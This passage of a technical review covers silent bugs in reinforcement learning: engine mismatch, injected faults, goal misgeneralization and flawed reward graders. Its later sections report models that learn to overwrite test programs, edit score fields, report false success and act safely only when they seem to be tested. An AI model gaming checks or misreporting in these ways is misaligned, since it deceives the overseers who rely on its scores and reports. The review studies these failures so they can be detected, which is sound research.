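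The policy gradient assumes that the answers come from the same policy whose probabilities appear in the formula, which is called on-policy training. If the answers come from a slightly different policy, training becomes off-policy and the average update is biased. *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, an August 2025 post by Yao, Liu and colleagues, drew wide attention to this problem. It reported that for certain tokens, one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. The mismatch counts as a bug even though no single line of code is wrong, because the developers meant the engines to agree and the problem disappears when they do.

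The training and inference engines give most tokens nearly the same probability, and the harm seems to come from rare exceptions. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, traces collapsed answers to a few tokens, or even one, where the inference engine gave a probability above 0.4 and the training engine gave about 0.01. The probabilities for the other tokens in the same answer typically differed by about 0.001. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialized sub-networks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through, and that the effect spreads through all later layers.

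Yao and colleagues proposed a repair that is a form of importance sampling. It multiplies each token's update by the training engine's probability for that token divided by the inference engine's. A token with a probability of 0.3 in the training engine and 0.6 in the inference engine gets a weight of 0.5, because the inference engine produces it twice as often as the training engine would. A token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01 would get a weight of 40 and could dominate the update, so the method caps the weights. The cap makes training more stable but brings back some bias. Several widely used training libraries adopted the method within weeks.

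Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attributed the mismatch to the number format. Most labs train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is about 1.0010, so rounding errors are smaller. On long answers, FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved competition problems about equally well in either format, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem with BF16.

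Qi and colleagues compared repairs on a task where they knew what a correct program should achieve. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve each problem some of the time, sound training should bring its accuracy close to 100%. They ran the test in two training libraries, VeRL and Oat, and report in a footnote that they found and fixed an unrelated bug in VeRL's version of the algorithm.

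*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard inference engine, so that the mismatch was the only difference between the runs.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Li, Zhou and Lan separated rounding from a second source of mismatch, the inference engine's use of old weights while training moves on. They trained small models on Countdown, a number puzzle. Giving every token the same reward produces no change on average when the training and inference engines match, but it produces a steady drift when they don't. One of the repairs they tested, score centering,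 subtracts this drift.

| Repair | Study | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weight for each token | Qi and colleagues | Accuracy peaks at 73% (VeRL) or 84% (Oat), then collapses | Peaks at 82% or 88%, then collapses |
| One weight for each whole answer, dropping extreme cases | Qi and colleagues | As above | 95%, stable but slow |
| FP16 in both engines | Qi and colleagues | As above | 99%, stable |
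| Bit-for-bit matching engines | *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* | Reward reaches 0.574, then falls to 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Score centering, with an 8-bit inference engine | Li and colleagues | 26.4% accuracy | 46.5%, the same as matched training |

The gains carried over to problems outside the training set. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qi and colleagues measured 39% with FP16 and 34% with the best BF16 repair. The model trained with VeXact scored 53.4% on the same competition, while the vLLM run fell from 29.3% to 6.7%.

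Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause of the mismatch. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that it grows during training along with the noise in the updates, and they treat it by lowering the learning rate on a schedule. The measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that both explanations are partly right, because the rounding error stays roughly constant while the error from old weights compounds. A repair that works for one error can fail for the other, as score centering did when it fully restored accuracy with the 8-bit engine but reached only 12.2% with old weights, compared with 32.0% when combined with importance sampling.

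The repairs also depend on implementation details. Yu and colleagues designed a cap that tightens as the model grows more confident in a token. In their first version, the cap for very confident tokens became finer than the precision of the stored probabilities, so it acted on rounding error. Adding a minimum for the cap, a one-line change, raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 34.8%.

### How visible the mismatch is

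Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Speed Kills Stability* that the mismatch can "silently kill" training. It is easy to see that reward has collapsed but hard to see why. In one VeXact comparison on a smaller model, reward under vLLM fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. The usual estimates of how far each update moved the policy stayed nearly flat and close to those of the healthy run, so they would not have helped an engineer find the fault.

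Milder cases may be mistaken for success. In the Countdown experiment with the 8-bit engine, uncorrected training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 26.4%, while a matched run with correct training raised it to 46.5%. Without the matched run, researchers would have seen only that accuracy had roughly tripled.

The VeXact researchers also checked, after each of the first ten steps of a run, whether tokens with a positive advantage had become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Under vLLM, 17.3% of tokens had moved the wrong way, and under VeXact none had. The researchers conclude that the mismatch changes the effective objective of training. That is mathematically true, but the evidence fits a capability loss rather than an objective shift, because the model earned less of the reward for correct answers and showed no sign of having become good at anything else.

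### What scores leave out

Henderson and colleagues give an example of an agent scoring well with the wrong behaviour. In Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot should swim forward, but an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, more than the average of 107 for their PPO agents. The team urges researchers to publish videos of their agents as well as returns.

An agent can also score well while part of its training algorithm is failing. PPO's clipping rule is meant to limit how far updates change the probabilities of actions. Engstrom and colleagues measured these changes and found that the largest consistently exceeded the limit, even though the agents kept earning good returns. The researchers also removed the clipping rule, retuned the rest of the algorithm, and got returns close to standard PPO's, so nobody could have determined from the returns alone whether the rule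 was working.

Differential testing makes this blind spot larger, because researchers investigate only where scores disagree. Hundal and colleagues examined the nine games in which the good libraries differed. In the other 47, two agents could have earned the same points by different means without anyone noticing. A mistake shared by all five libraries would not have shown up either. Fault-injection experiments avoid the problem of shared mistakes, because the researchers know which faults they introduced.

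In addition to scores, Li and colleagues measured how far each trained model's word probabilities were from those of a correctly trained model, using the distance between two correct runs with different randomness as the unit. Uncorrected training with the 8-bit engine ended 12.7 units away, and score centering reduced this to 0.8. This is a better test than accuracy because it can detect models that score alike but behave differently. But it only measures the size of a difference, so a model that has become less capable and one that has acquired a new goal could be equally far away.

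The comparisons of PPO libraries and the repairs to language-model training did not test whether a bug had shifted the objective an agent learned or only made the agent weaker. Average scores can hide this difference. In the grid from Pardo and colleagues, which has goals worth 50 and 20 points, suppose one agent always walks to the 20-point goal and another heads for the 50-point goal but gets lost 60% of the time. Ignoring the cost of steps, both average 20 points, although the first has a shifted objective and the second is only weak. More practice under correct code would help the second agent without revealing anything about the first. Telling them apart requires recording where each agent goes, or moving the goals and watching again. A repair can reveal more when the original study measured a particular behaviour, as in the repaired RLHF study on models that mislead people.

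## Experiments that inject faults on purpose

In mutation testing, a researcher takes a working program, deliberately inserts a mistake, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the program's tests. If every test still passes, the tests would probably also have missed the same mistake made by accident.

In reinforcement learning, a researcher puts a fault in the training code, trains an agent, and sees which checks of the training run or the agent detect it. Because scores vary between random seeds, careful studies compare a group of agents trained with the fault to a group trained without it.

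### Faults that the score reveals or misses

Several of the researchers who counted silent bugs in Keras later helped build RLMutation, a tool that can insert 11 kinds of fault, drawn largely from published catalogues of real mistakes. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool and its tests on two small tasks: CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and LunarLander, where it fires engines to land a spacecraft. The team trained 20 agents with each fault in each of the six combinations of task and training algorithm (PPO, A2C or DQN), and used a statistical test to compare their scores with those of 20 healthy agents.

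| Fault | What it does | Combinations where the score test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss function | Training minimizes the wrong formula | 6 of 6 |
| Missing state update | The agent's view of the situation never changes during training | 6 of 6 |
| Repeated observation | The agent gets the previous step's observation and reward | 2 of 6 |
| Reward noise | Random amounts are added to every reward | 1 of 6 |
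| Missing terminal state | Training loses the record of how the episode ended | 1 of 6 |

Agents trained with the wrong loss function did so badly that every test exposed the fault. Tambon and colleagues consider such faults trivial and suggest that testers can probably ignore them.

Reward noise was much harder to detect. On CartPole with PPO, the healthy agents all reached the maximum score of 500, and none of the 20 agents trained on noisy rewards scored below 90% of its healthy counterpart. Theory predicts this for noise that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. A second statistical test, designed to be more sensitive, still missed reward noise in four of the six combinations.

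Some faults showed up only when the researchers changed the task after training. In CartPole they varied the masses of the cart and pole, and in LunarLander the gravity and engine power. Three of the four altered versions of CartPole distinguished PPO agents trained on noisy rewards from healthy ones, and three of four also revealed the missing terminal state. The faulty agents balanced the original pole about as well as the healthy agents did, but not after the masses changed. Changing the task helped much less in LunarLander, where, with PPO, one of eight versions revealed the noise and none revealed the missing terminal state.

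### Faults that programmers report

An injected fault is informative only if programmers make mistakes like it. For *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) looked for real mistakes in 2,787 items from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They focused on people who use an established library, because those who write an algorithm from scratch make different mistakes. At least two researchers labelled each item, and the team sorted the faults into 48 types.

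In theory, some of the 48 faults can change which policy is best. Programmers chose a poor discount factor, marked timeouts incorrectly, and wrote reward functions that did not cover everything the agent might do. Others added a shaping bonus without setting its potential to zero at the end of the episode, which breaks the condition that keeps such bonuses from changing the best policy.

Thomas and colleagues turned the catalogue into 15 faults that a tool could inject, and implemented eight. Only one of the eight, a changed discount factor, comes from the catalogue's reward category. The tool omits the other two reward faults on their list because they need custom code for each task. The experiments therefore give more evidence about faults in training settings, such as too few episodes or too little exploration, than about faults in the agent's reward.

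The researchers' chance of detecting a changed discount factor depended on the starting conditions in which they tested the agents. On LunarLander with PPO, starts that the healthy agent handled comfortably exposed the fault in 10% of the pairs of healthy and faulty agents, compared with 67% for starts where a neural network predicted that the faulty agent would fail.

In both cases, the researchers measured only whether the agent completed the task, so a lander that crashed and one that skilfully flew somewhere else would both count as failures.

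### Faults between the environment and the trainer

The code that runs the environment and the code that trains the policy are often separate programs, sometimes on different machines. They exchange observations, actions and rewards at every step, and a mistake in this exchange may raise no error. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) injected up to 23 such faults into PPO training and measured which checks detected them.

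They used four simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Pendulum (the agent swings a pendulum up and holds it upright) and Pusher (a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a goal). Some faults replaced a value with zero, with the value from the previous step, or with the value from another copy of the environment running in parallel. Others rounded values, skipped steps or misreported how an episode ended. Each fault affected either a single value in the whole run, 1% of the values it could reach, or all of them, and on Pendulum they also tried 0.1% and 10%. They ran every version with three seeds, for a total of 900 faulty runs.

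Two of the checks used only the learning curve. The first, the gain threshold, required the average return to rise during training by more than a preset amount, 500 points on Pendulum. The second flagged a run if its final return was more than three standard deviations from the average final return of ten fault-free seeds.

When a fault affected only some values, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of runs on any task, and the comparison with fault-free seeds caught at most 21%. When a fault affected every value, the gain threshold caught only 33% to 48% of runs, depending on the task. The table shows how many of the three Pendulum runs each check flagged for some of the faults that affected every value.

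| Fault, affecting every value | Gain threshold | Comparison with fault-free seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards replaced by zero | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Observations swapped with another copy's | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Actions limited to half their range | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rewards one step late | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Time limits reported as true endings | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Many faults didn't show up in the curves because correct runs vary a great deal. On Hopper, changing a single value moved the final return by a median of 197 points, while the standard deviation across fault-free seeds was 259. A fault could therefore lower the final return there by more than 700 points and stay within three standard deviations.

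To find out whether the undetected faults had harmed the policies, Gou and Lu ran each trained policy for 50 episodes in a fresh environment without the fault. Of the 900 faulty runs, 728 had passed both curve checks, and only five of those produced policies that scored more than three standard deviations below the average for fault-free seeds. All five were on Pendulum, and they might have been unlucky seeds, since there were so few fault-free runs for comparison. Another 106 policies scored that badly, but at least one curve check had flagged each of those runs. The curve checks missed most of the faulty runs but caught nearly all the ones in which the fault clearly reduced the score.

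The faults still affected training. In 888 of the 900 runs, the final weights differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed. One wrong value early in training changes the rest of the run, much as a new seed would, but the final agent usually performs about as well.

### When the log is wrong

Pendulum and Pusher subtract points for being away from the goal, so the best possible return is zero. In the runs where every reward became zero, the logged return was zero throughout training, which looked like perfect performance. In a clean environment, however, the Pendulum policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639, and the Pusher policies between −99 and −129.

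Both curve checks flagged the Pendulum runs because their curves started at zero and stayed there, showing no improvement. Someone who looked only at the final score would have concluded that the agent had mastered the task. This one fault caused both a capability loss and oversight damage, since it removed everything the agent could learn from and made the recorded score perfect.

Gou and Lu also injected two faults that affected only the trainer's log. One dropped the first reward of each episode, and the other counted each episode one step short. The policies were identical to those from correct runs, but the reported numbers were wrong. If such a fault affected the log of only one method in a comparison, it could make that method look better or worse than it was.

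The researchers found a real fault of this kind in version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments. In one of its modes, the code that records results dropped the first reward of every episode after the first. They confirmed this with a toy environment that gave a reward of 1 on the first step, 2 on the second, and so on up to 5. Every episode should have been logged with a return of 15, but each one after the first was logged as 14. The developers fixed the fault in version 1.4.

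Users of other libraries had reported faults that affected training itself. PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, converted some continuous actions to whole numbers, so an agent could not apply a force of 0.7. A version of Tianshou, one of the five libraries in the PPO comparison, dropped the rewards an agent received during its opponent's move. In many board games, a player loses on the opponent's move. If the penalty for losing arrived then, this fault would have removed it, leaving the agent no reason to prefer a draw to a loss.

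### The step ledger

The check that worked best, which Gou and Lu call a step ledger, uses records of each step instead of scores. One piece of code beside the environment records every observation the environment gives out, every action it receives and every reward it returns. Another beside the trainer records what the trainer sends and receives. A program then compares the two records step by step, and any difference is a fault.

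The researchers kept a ledger for 585 faulty runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher. It detected the fault in every run and identified the first step at which a value had changed and the kind of value it was. It raised no false alarms in the 81 runs on these tasks that had no fault between the environment and the trainer. On Pendulum, recording added a median of 3% to the training time.

Gou and Lu point out that the perfect detection rate follows from how they define these faults, as differences between the two records. The useful findings are that the method adds little overhead and needs no fault-free run for comparison, which a developer with an unknown bug wouldn't have. It also works when the environment and trainer are on different machines, where tiny arithmetic differences rule out comparing final weights.

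A ledger can't detect a mistake inside the environment. If the reward code has a wrong sign, the trainer receives exactly the wrong reward that the environment sent, so the two records match. They also match if the trainer uses a wrong discount factor. The ledger protects against errors in passing rewards along, but the faults most likely to redirect an agent are often in how the code computes or uses rewards.

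Other automatic checks have similar gaps. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that runs 18 checks on a neural network. The tool detected far more injected silent bugs than the checks it replaces, and it found a real one in a widely used library. But in two independent collections of real silent bugs, most were outside the network, where the tool can't detect them. A high detection rate for injected faults therefore poorly predicts how many real bugs a tool would find.

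### Faults designed to change the goal

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to inject faults that should leave an agent skilled but pursuing the wrong goal. One of the environments is a six-by-six grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1, and pits that subtract 5.

One fault changes the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A treasure worth 10 that is two steps farther away than a treasure worth 1 is then worth only 0.9 (10 × 0.3²) by comparison, so an agent that can take only one of them should choose the smaller treasure.

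A second fault is reward clipping, a common technique that limits each reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, both treasures are worth 1 point and the agent should take the nearer one. A third fault cuts the large treasure's reward from 10 to 1.5.

The resulting agent should avoid the pits and walk efficiently to a small treasure nearby. A merely weak agent would also score lower, but it would not consistently choose small treasures.

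Rachum and colleagues want to use these faults to compare explanation methods, which show why an agent acts as it does. A language model that writes code will receive the broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, and try to repair the agent. Its score will be the share of the lost performance that the repair restores. A second copy of the model will get no explanation, and a third will get a plain description of the fault. The researchers predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a true but irrelevant symptom. They have not run the comparison yet.

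Experiments with people give mixed results. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. They showed 60 people one video of this agent and one of a normal agent. In both videos the agent destroyed all the enemies and avoided every bullet, so the result of the game did not reveal which agent was flawed. The participants then saw explanations made by one of two methods.

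The first method generated pictures of how the game would have to change for the agent to act differently. Before seeing them, 17 of 30 people picked out the faulty agent, and afterwards 27 did. Nobody in this group had identified the specific fault from the videos, but 60% did after seeing the pictures. The second method retrieved similar moments from real games and did not produce a similar improvement. Correct answers fell from 19 of 30 to 14, though the drop was not statistically significant.

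In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognize an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and ghosts. A third gained half a point for every step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point per step, so it did best by dying quickly. The last two rewards differ only in sign, so the fourth agent is a good example of what a sign error can produce.

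One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and chose among the four goals, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the picture that influence the next action | 22.5% |

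The video helped most overall, but people who saw it recognized the agent that was trying to die only 45% of the time and mistook it for the surviving agent 21% of the time. The description of expected rewards did slightly better for this agent, at 50.5%, probably because the rewards were negative. Towers and colleagues also found that people were often far too confident in their answers, so a developer's feeling of having understood an agent is weak evidence that they have.

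*ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts how different earlier actions could have prevented a crash. These explanations did not help them find and correct failures significantly better than explanations that only identified the actions responsible.

In these experiments, even experts often get help that they would not have with a real silent bug. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) asked 15 specialists to diagnose faults injected into a CartPole program, but marked for them where the faults were in the code.

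### Testing for a changed objective

The results from injected faults support the view that bugs mostly reduce performance or have no effect, but the tasks made this result likely. In Pendulum, the agent gets a reward at each of about 100,000 steps, so a single wrong reward hardly matters. A language model may get only one reward for a long answer, so one error gives the whole answer the wrong score. Gou and Lu warn that their result may not hold when rewards are rare or tasks are long.

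Pendulum also has only one goal, so a fault cannot redirect the agent to another. Reporting time limits as true endings went unnoticed there, but the same kind of mistake changed which goal the agent chose in the two-goal grid from Pardo and colleagues.

A better test would put the trained agent in situations where the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did this with agents trained in simple video games. In one game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is normally placed at random. The researchers trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to reach it reliably. When they then put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

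Langosco and colleagues made this change deliberately, but a bug could easily do the same. If the code that places the cheese always used the same random number, the mouse would get the same training. The reward code would be correct, the learning curve would look normal, and a step ledger would show no differences. Thomas and colleagues include failure to vary the starting state in their list of 48 types of real fault, although their tool does not inject it. The maze result is therefore good evidence that a plausible bug could shift an agent's objective without lowering its training score.

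The same study distinguished a changed objective from a loss of ability. In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, they counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but still reached the end of the level as pursuing the wrong goal. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

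*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores an agent on the intended goal and adds a second score for how well it would have done if the substitute had been the goal, although training never used the substitute. A low first score with a high second score indicates a changed objective. If both are low, the agent is probably just weak. The researchers also test agents in levels where the two goals coincide, to confirm that they can still play.

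Fault injection suits this method because a researcher who has put a fault in the reward already knows what the faulty code rewards, and can use that as the second score. In the treasure grid, the researcher would move the treasures around and record which ones the agent takes. In general it is hard to guess which substitute an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to show that the CoinRun agent was moving right and not heading for the wall beside the coin. Agents trained on correct code need the same test, because an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the mouse did. Only a difference between the two groups would show that the fault had changed the objective.

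## Experiments that train language models on flawed rewards

Most fault-injection experiments use small control tasks, which give an agent little to pursue besides the intended goal. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many habits, and a reward can strengthen any of them, including ones developers don't want. Researchers have trained language models with graders that are random, inverted, careless or easy to cheat. The flaws were usually deliberate, but the results are still relevant to bugs because a planted loophole rewards the model in the same way as an accidental one.

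### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. If a bug had made the grader assign rewards at random, a team watching this benchmark would still have seen nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced.

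A random grader has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no learning. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping rule, which GRPO shares with PPO. The rule typically cancels a reward's push on a token once the token's probability has moved 20% in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits, 0.12 and 0.08. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the rule only blocks downward pushes, once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards push equally often in both directions, but because only the downward pushes on likely tokens are blocked, those tokens drift upward and the model does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code that it doesn't run, and the share of answers in this style rose from 65% to over 90%.

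Random rewards helped other model families much less. Gupta and Joshi report that Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers had finished the model.

That pattern suggests memorization. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the MATH-500 test before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account and locates the switch from reasoning to recall in particular layers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything.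 It argues that clipping mainly makes the outputs less varied, and that the gains depend on how strong the model already is.

Researchers have not settled this dispute, but the model clearly had unused ability before training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a "spurious prompt" improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the grader works. As a simple control, Gupta and Joshi recommend training a second copy of the model on random rewards to see how much of the gain remains.

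### How much noise a run tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with some of the unit-test results flipped, then scored the trained models with the correct tests. When they flipped every result for a randomly chosen 20% of problems at each step, the final score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached with no flipped results. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

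The harm also depended on how the errors were grouped. The table shows the best score from runs in which 10% of results were wrong. Each of the last two rows comes from only two runs.

| What the noise flips | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 |
| Every result for every answer to a problem | 89.1 |
| Every result for a single answer | 86.4 |
| A single test result for a single answer | 85.4 |

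GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain this. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a problem. If an error flips all eight rewards, they are still equal, so the policy doesn't change. If the error flips only one, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the other seven get about +0.4 each, so the update strongly discourages a correct answer. A server failure that rejects every answer to a problem may therefore do less damage than occasional timeouts that reject single answers.

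Tolerance of flawed rewards also varies between models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the reported robustness may be due more to Qwen than to reinforcement learning in general.

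Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a data error had made training look more robust than it is. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues had used wrong answers as the answer key, and accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by up to 24 points. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to match the same answer in a different format.

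They removed 16.4% of the data and trained again on answers that really were wrong. The resulting model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded simply for putting an answer in a box. However, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, so anyone comparing only the reward curves would have preferred the worse run. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so it could match them easily by repeating its usual mistakes.

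Zhu and Kang also trained the model with an answer key of random whole numbers, after which it scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. Shao and colleagues' random rewards were different because they went to half of all answers, whatever those answers were. A key of random numbers rewards almost no answers, and only specific wrong ones. An answer file shifted by one row would probably have a similar effect, since it would pair each problem with an unrelated answer.

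Ordinary human mistakes in training data also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

The damage can extend to skills outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a noisy mathematics grader in which Llama 3.2 3B's score on a school science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9. That is still a capability loss, but a team that tested only mathematics would have missed most of it.

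### Errors already present in reward models

In RLHF, the reward is often wrong even when the code works. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open-source reward model's scores with the human judgements it was trained on, which covered 160,800 pairs of answers. In 26% of pairs, the model scored the answer the person had rejected higher.

Some of those human judgements were probably mistakes. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs. It agreed with the person on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the person both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the person both times.

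A small random bug could easily go unnoticed among so many errors. If a bug swapped the person's choice in 2% of these pairs, the measured disagreement would rise from 26% to about 27%. The bug would probably do little harm to training, since random flips at that rate barely weaken the signal.

The same background could hide a worse bug. If all the swapped pairs were about medicine, the total would still be about 27%, but the reward model might learn to prefer bad medical advice. Some of the reward model's ordinary errors also follow a pattern a policy could exploit. When Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to disagree with people.

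### Loopholes that models learn to use

Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a grader that was correct except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct grader and 0.6% when the word was "python". When the grader instead accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger, multiplied by the extra reward it earned by doing so.

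Chance also affects the outcome. In another experiment in their review, ten runs used the same flawed language model to judge answers to mathematics problems, and five of them collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. In a study where eight models could overwrite the program that tested their code, only two learned to cheat. In a similar setting, a model's first attempts to cheat failed and it went back to honest work, but it later found a method that worked. A run that looks healthy halfway through may therefore still go wrong.

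*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested a wider range of flaws. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research built four training environments and never told the models to cheat. The table is based on the descriptions in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

| Environment | Flaw | What models learned |
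|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | Writing style reveals whether a request is a test | To behave safely only when the request looks like a test |
| Self-grading | The model reports whether its own answer is right, and audits are rare | To report success whatever the answer |
| Summarization | The reward counts word sequences shared with a reference text | To copy text that raises the count |
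| Coding | The submission contains a score field that the model can edit | To change the score without solving the task |

The coding environment is the closest to an ordinary bug, because a programmer could easily leave a score field writable by accident. The first environment resembles the maze in which the cheese was always in the same corner. Its flaw is an accidental pattern in the training data that the model learns to rely on.

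Models often learned these exploits. According to IBM Research, models in the first two environments found the exploit by chance, earned a reward and repeated it more often, while in summarization, cheating was rewarded from the start. Scores on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or rose as cheating became more common, so a team that monitored only performance could have concluded that training was going well.

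The exploits transfer "in structured but limited ways", according to the paper's own summary, although IBM Research calls them broadly generalizable. They also spread when the researchers trained a second model on a cheating model's outputs. In several cases, cheating that a model had learned through reinforcement learning was harder to remove than cheating it had copied. Fixing the bug may not be enough, because the cheating can remain in the model and in any model trained on its outputs.

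### From cheating to following the grader

An exploit is more dangerous if it changes behaviour outside the task where the model learned it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. This may happen because the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

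Inoculation prompting can reduce the problem by changing the training prompt to ask for or permit the hack, so that the model is following instructions when it cheats. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still leave unwanted behaviour. It is also hard to apply to a silent bug, because developers cannot describe a loophole they haven't found. They could give the model general permission to exploit the grader, but this might encourage it to look for loopholes.

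Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), one of the study's authors, distinguishes this from reward hacking. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader, so it could not have been reward-seeking. A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects a grader to notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

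In normal training, a reward-seeking model and one that wants to do the task can behave identically. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

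grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

If the first copy writes in the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Testing only one copy could be misleading, because it might use a style more often just from exposure to so much text about it.

The researchers applied this test to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their tendency to favour one party over another changed much less when neither was the grader, so the models had not simply become more obedient.

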